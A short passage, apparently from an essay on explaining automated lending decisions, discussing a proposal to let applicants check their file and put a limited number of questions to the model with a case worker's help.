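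Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data, since a counterfactual may not include the incorrect figure. A lender could instead show the applicant her file and ask whether it is correct.

They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and has seen similar decisions. This is close to the access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. The limit is needed because, with enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. An applicant with ten questions would do well to check her file and correct any errors first, then use the questions to find out things she cannot learn from it, such as whether the answer would change if she were a man.
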